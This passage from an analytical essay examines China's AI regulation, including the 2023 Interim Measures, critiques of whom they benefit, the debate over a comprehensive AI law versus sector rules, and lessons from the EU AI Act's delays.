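The episode partly supports Xue. Officials published an imperfect text and corrected it within three months, dropping demands that no company could have met. If they had tried to get everything right first, they might still have been drafting it a year later. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, interpreted the revised text as a sign that officials wanted to avoid stifling innovation through over-regulation.

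But the correction happened before the rule took effect, during consultation with companies and experts and bargaining among ministries. These are stages of the process that Xue told Kuo takes too long. If the agency had skipped them to save time, companies would have had to make every answer true and meet a three-month deadline for retraining. The lesson for an agile regulator is to keep consultation short, since a month was enough here to expose the worst faults. This case is weaker evidence for changing rules once they are in force, which is the more distinctive part of Xue's proposal.

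Officials seem to have done little of that. More than three years later, the Interim Measures are still interim, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists them among the rules companies must follow. Regulators have mostly responded to new problems by issuing additional texts. The 2025 labelling measures added detail to one existing duty. For AI companions, officials wrote separate interim measures, recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance*, and did not change the 2023 text. *China AI Policy Research*, from zh-ai-community, also lists official opinions on AI agents from May 2026 and a third version of a national AI safety framework from September.

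A commentary in China Daily defends the approach as "layered and adaptive". Adding a rule is quicker than reopening an old one, and it spares companies from relearning duties they already know, but overlaps accumulate. Wang Ran objected that a third rule repeated much of the first two, and there are now more than three. If a provision in the 2023 text turns out to be mistaken, a new text on companions or agents will not remove it. Agile governance in Xue's sense would have officials go back and remove such provisions, but China has so far added far more than it has removed.

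The word "interim" in the title also creates uncertainty for the industry. Zhang argues that the lenient text of July 2023 reassured investors, but that its temporary status makes it a weaker commitment because the government could tighten it later.

### Who benefits from the rules

Zhang's main criticism is that the Interim Measures and similar local laws offer "little protective value to the Chinese public" and chiefly help the industry. Her argument draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who holds that a law can change behaviour by informing and coordinating people, as well as through its penalties. In China, she argues, businesses and officials look to new laws for signs of what the leadership wants, and they learned from the July text that it wanted growth. Investors had lost confidence after the technology crackdown, youth unemployment had passed 20% in June 2023, and American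 chip controls had made AI a matter of national rivalry. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has its own reasons not to regulate them strictly.

She adds that the text gives the public few new rights. Much of it repeats existing law, and it leaves difficult questions unanswered. Providers may not infringe intellectual property when they train a model, for instance, but the Measures do not define infringement. She sees a precedent in the E-Commerce Law. Its first draft contained eight detailed provisions on data protection, most of which were dropped after lobbying by technology companies. She warns that, in the long run, such leniency could cause regulation to fall behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters.

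The best reply is that some of the discarded duties would have protected nobody. If every provider breaks a rule that all output must be true, officials can enforce it only selectively, and users gain only a false sense of security. As Jia and Wang pointed out, dropping the real-name requirement arguably helped users because it appeared to let them use chatbots anonymously. The Measures also add to other protections, including the right under the algorithm provisions to switch off personalised recommendation.

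Later rules strengthen this reply, since Zhang wrote before the labelling measures and the rule on AI companions. A government concerned only with helping industry would probably not have imposed the companion rule. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, some major platforms suspended their human-like role-play features while they reviewed the new requirements. The Star reported that the draft rule barred companies from designing companions to replace social interaction, and that analysts thought several of its provisions would be technically hard to meet.

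The reply does not account for every change made in 2023, though. A ban on profiling users from what they type into a chatbot was feasible, and so were fines. Removing them reduced the burden on companies without benefiting users. The strictest surviving duties, on political content and on services that can sway opinion, serve the state's control over speech at least as much as they serve the public. Zhang's criticism is therefore persuasive about the Interim Measures but too broad for the Chinese rules as they stand in 2026.

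Xue has not answered her on record, and he might accept much of her description. In his history of the car, he treats law as something that helps a technology spread, which is close to the purpose she gives for the Interim Measures. He also told the *People's Daily* that society cannot let itself be "pushed along" by the companies building large models, "with no say in where they lead". The Interim Measures give the public a right to complain to the authorities about a service, but no part in deciding what companies may build.

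## Whether China should pass a single AI law

Xue does not appear to have said in public whether China should pass a comprehensive AI law. On 23 March 2026 he called for a tiered, inclusive and prudent system for supervising AI agents, according to the China Development Research Foundation's brief, but did not say what kind of legal text should create it. In the speech that Pekingnology translated that summer, he listed the rules China already has and the institutions AI still needs, and a national AI law was on neither list. In his article of 8 October, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026), he criticises the EU over its AI Act but does not mention a Chinese equivalent. Some of his interviews are on video, including *专访薛澜：AI治理是全球公共产品* (2026) from 20 November, so he may have made a passing remark that has not been published in writing.

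Anything further is inference from his general argument. His remark to Kuo that AI regulators "can't be comprehensive" does not show that he opposes a comprehensive AI law. He was using "comprehensive" to describe a rule that leaves no gaps, whereas a comprehensive AI law is a single statute for the whole field, which could be short and leave most details to later rules.

Xue's list of missing institutions is, if anything, a reason to legislate, because it includes liability when AI fails and the ownership of data, and a departmental rule can do little about either. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told the *Procuratorate Daily* in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) that courts can use the Interim Measures to judge how much care a company should have taken, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding who owns a copyright or has infringed it. If the same is true of injuries caused by AI, only the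 legislature can give Xue what he wants. It could still do so by amending the Civil Code and the Copyright Law, without passing an AI law.

### The official course since 2023

In June 2023 the State Council listed a draft AI law in its yearly legislative plan, among the bills it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The 2024 plan repeated the entry. The 2025 plan listed no draft AI law and mentioned only legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

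Zhou Guangquan, vice-chair of the congress's Constitution and Law Committee, which examines bills before a vote, gave a similar signal that spring. Zhou, who is also dean of Tsinghua's law school, told a Beijing forum that AI needed regulation but that a comprehensive law was not immediately urgent, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). He was also reluctant to borrow the EU's risk-based approach, under which a company's duties depend on how dangerous a use of AI is. Xue also favours tiers of supervision, but he and his colleagues would sort industries by each industry's characteristics, so Zhou's doubts about the EU's approach may not apply to theirs.

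A year later, Wang Hongyu published an article in the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society*. He is a division chief in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's professional staff. According to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026), he built on a speech he gave in 2024 and set out new priorities while keeping to earlier policy thinking. An article by an official of his rank is evidence of how the staff are thinking, but it does not commit the legislature.

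The government used firmer language three weeks later. In its plan of 11 May 2026, the State Council, which can draft bills but not pass them, promised to speed up comprehensive legislation on AI's healthy development, according to *Legal Daily*'s *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). The Standing Committee was more reserved in its plan, published the same day. It listed AI among its preparatory projects and asked the bodies concerned to speed up research and drafting, but said the timing of any review would depend on circumstances.

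The most frequent public promises have come from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* reported in *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* (2026) that on 31 July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, said China would speed up work on an AI law. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Caixin reported his remarks in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) and noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law. Neither official gave a date for a first reading. In late 2026 the law is therefore still being researched and drafted, with more political support than in 2025. The NDRC's main business is economic growth, so its prominence suggests a law meant to promote the industry at least as much as restrain it.

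### The case for a general statute now

In 2024, a Beihang University journal published *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues. The editors wrote in their introduction that moving ahead with AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view, although scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and detailed rules.

Two groups of experts had already written drafts, neither of which has official status. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a model law in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It proposes a national AI office and a "negative list" of riskier activities that would need a government permit, including research and development. The second is the scholars' draft of March 2024, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence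 Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by CSET. It sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, lets companies train models on copyrighted works in most cases, and protects intellectual property in content that people make with AI's help. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), it also provides for closer supervision of "critical AI" and penalties for breaches.

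A statute could create a new kind of permit, which a departmental rule may not do under China's Administrative Licensing Law. The Cyberspace Administration therefore could not introduce the model law's negative list by itself. This matters for loss of control because a permit for certain kinds of research would apply before any release, inside the laboratories that the Interim Measures exempt. Xue's proposed red lines for self-improving AI would need a legal basis of this kind to bind Chinese companies.

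Scholars also argue that a statute would make China's AI rules more coherent. Wang Yi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences writes in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that the scattered provisions lack a common purpose, so some matters have no rule while others have several supervisors. She would make trust the central aim of a dedicated law, because she thinks lawmakers who try to balance efficiency, safety and innovation reach a deadlock. Fu Xinhao, Chang Le and Su Hong argue in *智能之治* (2026) that existing laws on data and personal information each deal with a single component of AI, and that no higher law connects the separate rules.

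A common purpose may help less than Wang Yi hopes, because "trust" is as broad as "development and security", and officials would still have to choose between a stricter and a looser duty in each case. The better argument for a statute is that it can provide powers and remedies that ministries cannot create through coordination.

### The case for separate rules first

Zhi Zhenfeng, another researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made the fullest case for waiting in his interview with *Legal Daily*. He wants regulators to continue with what Chinese lawyers call "small, fast, nimble" (小快灵) legislation and pass a single law once conditions allow. He argues that AI's uses differ so much that a rule for one field can be more exact than a law for all of them, which would tend to be reduced to vague principles. Meanwhile, court cases, local legislation and trial schemes would provide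 experience for a national law.

Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University goes further. He told the *Procuratorate Daily* that China should pursue its aims for AI mostly through existing branches of law. Legislators would identify a problem, revise the relevant provision, watch how it worked and revise it again. Of the proposals by Chinese legal scholars, Li's is the closest to Xue's idea of revisable rules, but Li would apply it to full statutes, where each revision has to go through the legislature.

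There is some evidence that small steps can lead to national rules. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses case studies of self-driving vehicles and financial AI to describe how pilot projects developed from local experiments into national standards. The magazine *Outlook*, in *瞭望丨AI立法地方探路* (2026), likewise presents the AI regulations that provinces and cities are now drafting as scouting for later national rules. But a local trial gives less warning of the effects of a chatbot or an open model, because these are available across the country from their first day, while a city can keep a self-driving taxi within a few districts and a regulator can limit a financial product to a few banks.

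Zhi's conditions for a single law are also demanding. Lawmakers would need to understand the underlying patterns of AI's development, how industry uses it, and how the present rules work in practice. If frontier models change as fast as Xue thinks, lawmakers may never meet the first condition, and waiting until they do would be the search for thoroughness that Xue criticises. The other two are more practical. After more than four years of algorithm filing, officials should know a good deal about what filing achieves, but they have had little time to learn about AI agents. Lawmakers could legislate on the familiar matters and leave the rest. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years include moving filing, transparency and security assessment from departmental rules to higher-ranking law at a suitable time.

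### A short framework law

A middle option is a law that sets principles, powers and procedures and leaves detailed duties to later rules. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), Zhang Linghan argued for such a law, in the style of the "general provisions" that open a Chinese code. Its goal would be development, and officials would complete the regulatory system step by step. In April 2026 she wrote in China Daily that the small, fast approach was part of a transition to a fuller and higher-ranking framework.

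Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, said in a *Legal Daily* interview with Zhi that such a framework might have two parts. One would name the social values and interests that everyone in the industry must consider. The other would settle who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei recommend a similar division in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024), with a general law, special rules beneath it, and duties that regulators adjust to each use.

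The line between a framework and a general statute is not clear. Zhang Linghan was also a lead drafter of the scholars' draft, which goes well beyond general provisions. Most of these scholars would probably accept some law eventually, but they disagree about how much it should contain and how soon to pass it.

A framework law fits agile governance best, although Xue has not endorsed one. It could set a stable procedure for changing the rules by specifying which agency may issue AI rules, whom the agency must consult and how soon it must review them. It could also set an expiry date for "interim" rules. A legal duty to review rules would address the lack of revision in China's record so far.

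Such a law could also change little. Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law already covers AI in a short, general provision, and an AI law might only repeat its promises at greater length. The opposite danger is that the law gives the Cyberspace Administration wide powers with few procedural limits. The agency could then act faster and impose heavier penalties, but companies would have no better idea of what to expect. The most important clauses for Xue's case would be those on consultation and review, which officials have the least reason to propose.

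### Whether separate rules leave gaps and overlaps

Existing law already covers some of the supposed gaps. In September 2025 the cyber police found that a company supplying training data had handled faces and other biometric data without the required privacy assessment. According to the *Procuratorate Daily*, local police penalised the company and ordered corrections without an AI law. In April 2026 another company drew a public outcry for having turned a former employee into an AI "digital human" that would keep working. Wu Xuan of Shanghai Normal University told the newspaper that an employee's face, voiceprint and recognisable way of speaking are personal information, and that existing law requires consent to collect them.

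Zeng pointed out a real gap in the Copyright Law, which has no special clause on using copyrighted work to train models. Some Chinese publishers now print a warning on the copyright page that nobody may use the book to train AI, but the warning's legal force is unclear. The scholars' draft would resolve the question largely in the developers' favour, but a revised Copyright Law could resolve it just as well.

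Liability is harder to settle by amending one law. Pan Jingui of Southwest University of Political Science and Law argues that an AI developer shapes what its system produces through its choice of data, its design and its filters. He concludes that the "safe harbour" rules, which protect platforms that only carry other people's content, do not easily apply. Several companies may also share responsibility for one output, since one may supply the data, another train the model and a third build the app. The question of who is liable can arise in copyright, privacy and injury cases, and if a general law answered it, each field would not need its own answer.

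A single law may reduce overlap between rules less than its supporters hope. The legislature could merge the filing and security-assessment duties that recur across the existing rules. But in its 2026 plan, the State Council promised both a comprehensive law and further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and important uses of AI. Wang Ruomeng repeated much of that list in November. Unless the new law repeals older rules, companies will have more texts to comply with once it passes.

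### The EU AI Act and the ageing of statutes

The European Union's AI Act is the main test of whether a general AI statute becomes outdated too quickly. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared before the European Parliament approved it in March 2024. Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels research institute Bruegel, explains the difficulty in *欧盟《人工智能法案》：未雨绸缪，抑或为时过早？* (2024). The Act is essentially a product-safety law, but people can adapt a general-purpose model to almost any use, so nobody can assess all its risks in advance or write a rule for each use. Legislators had to add duties for such models before they could finish the Act. Xue described this same problem to Kuo.

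The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In his October article, Xue called this a retreat (退坡) under pressure from industrial competition. He saw a deeper problem, that most economies choose to pull back when industrial competitiveness conflicts with regulatory ambition.

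This complaint is surprising from an advocate of revisable rules. A regulator who moves a deadline because companies are not ready is doing much of what agile governance recommends. The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. Xue could reply that revising a rule because regulators have learned something about it is different from giving way to industry. The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because the companies that want weaker rules also hold the evidence that a rule is unworkable. China's record raises the same problem, since industry objected to the draft of the Interim Measures before officials softened it. By the standard Xue applied to Europe, at least the removal of the fines looks like a retreat too, but he has not called it one.

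His criticism can also support his case against slow, comprehensive regulation. A broad statute imposes more costs on a single date than smaller rules do, so it gives industry more reason to lobby against that date. Xue did not make this argument in his October article, which was about international rivalry, but he ended the article by asking governments to turn existing agreements quickly into workable mechanisms instead of seeking a perfect plan.

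The European delay also shows that a legislature can change a general statute fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it was in force by the end of July 2026. China's rule on AI companions, which never went to the legislature, took about as long to go from first draft to taking effect. Chinese statutes have changed more slowly. The Cybersecurity Law went nine years without an amendment. A Chinese AI law full of technical detail could stay out of date for years, so Zhou and Zhi have good reason to be wary of one. The danger is much smaller for provisions on who pays for harm, which agency is responsible, or when a laboratory needs a permit, because these don't depend on how current models work.

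Drawing on China's separate rules, EuroHub4Sino (2024), a European network for research on China, suggests that the EU's next phase of AI regulation may work better sector by sector than through another broad act. Chinese officials, by contrast, are moving towards adding a general law to their existing sector rules. Having the sector rules first gives them one advantage over the EU, because they can see which duties companies have managed to meet before writing any into a statute.
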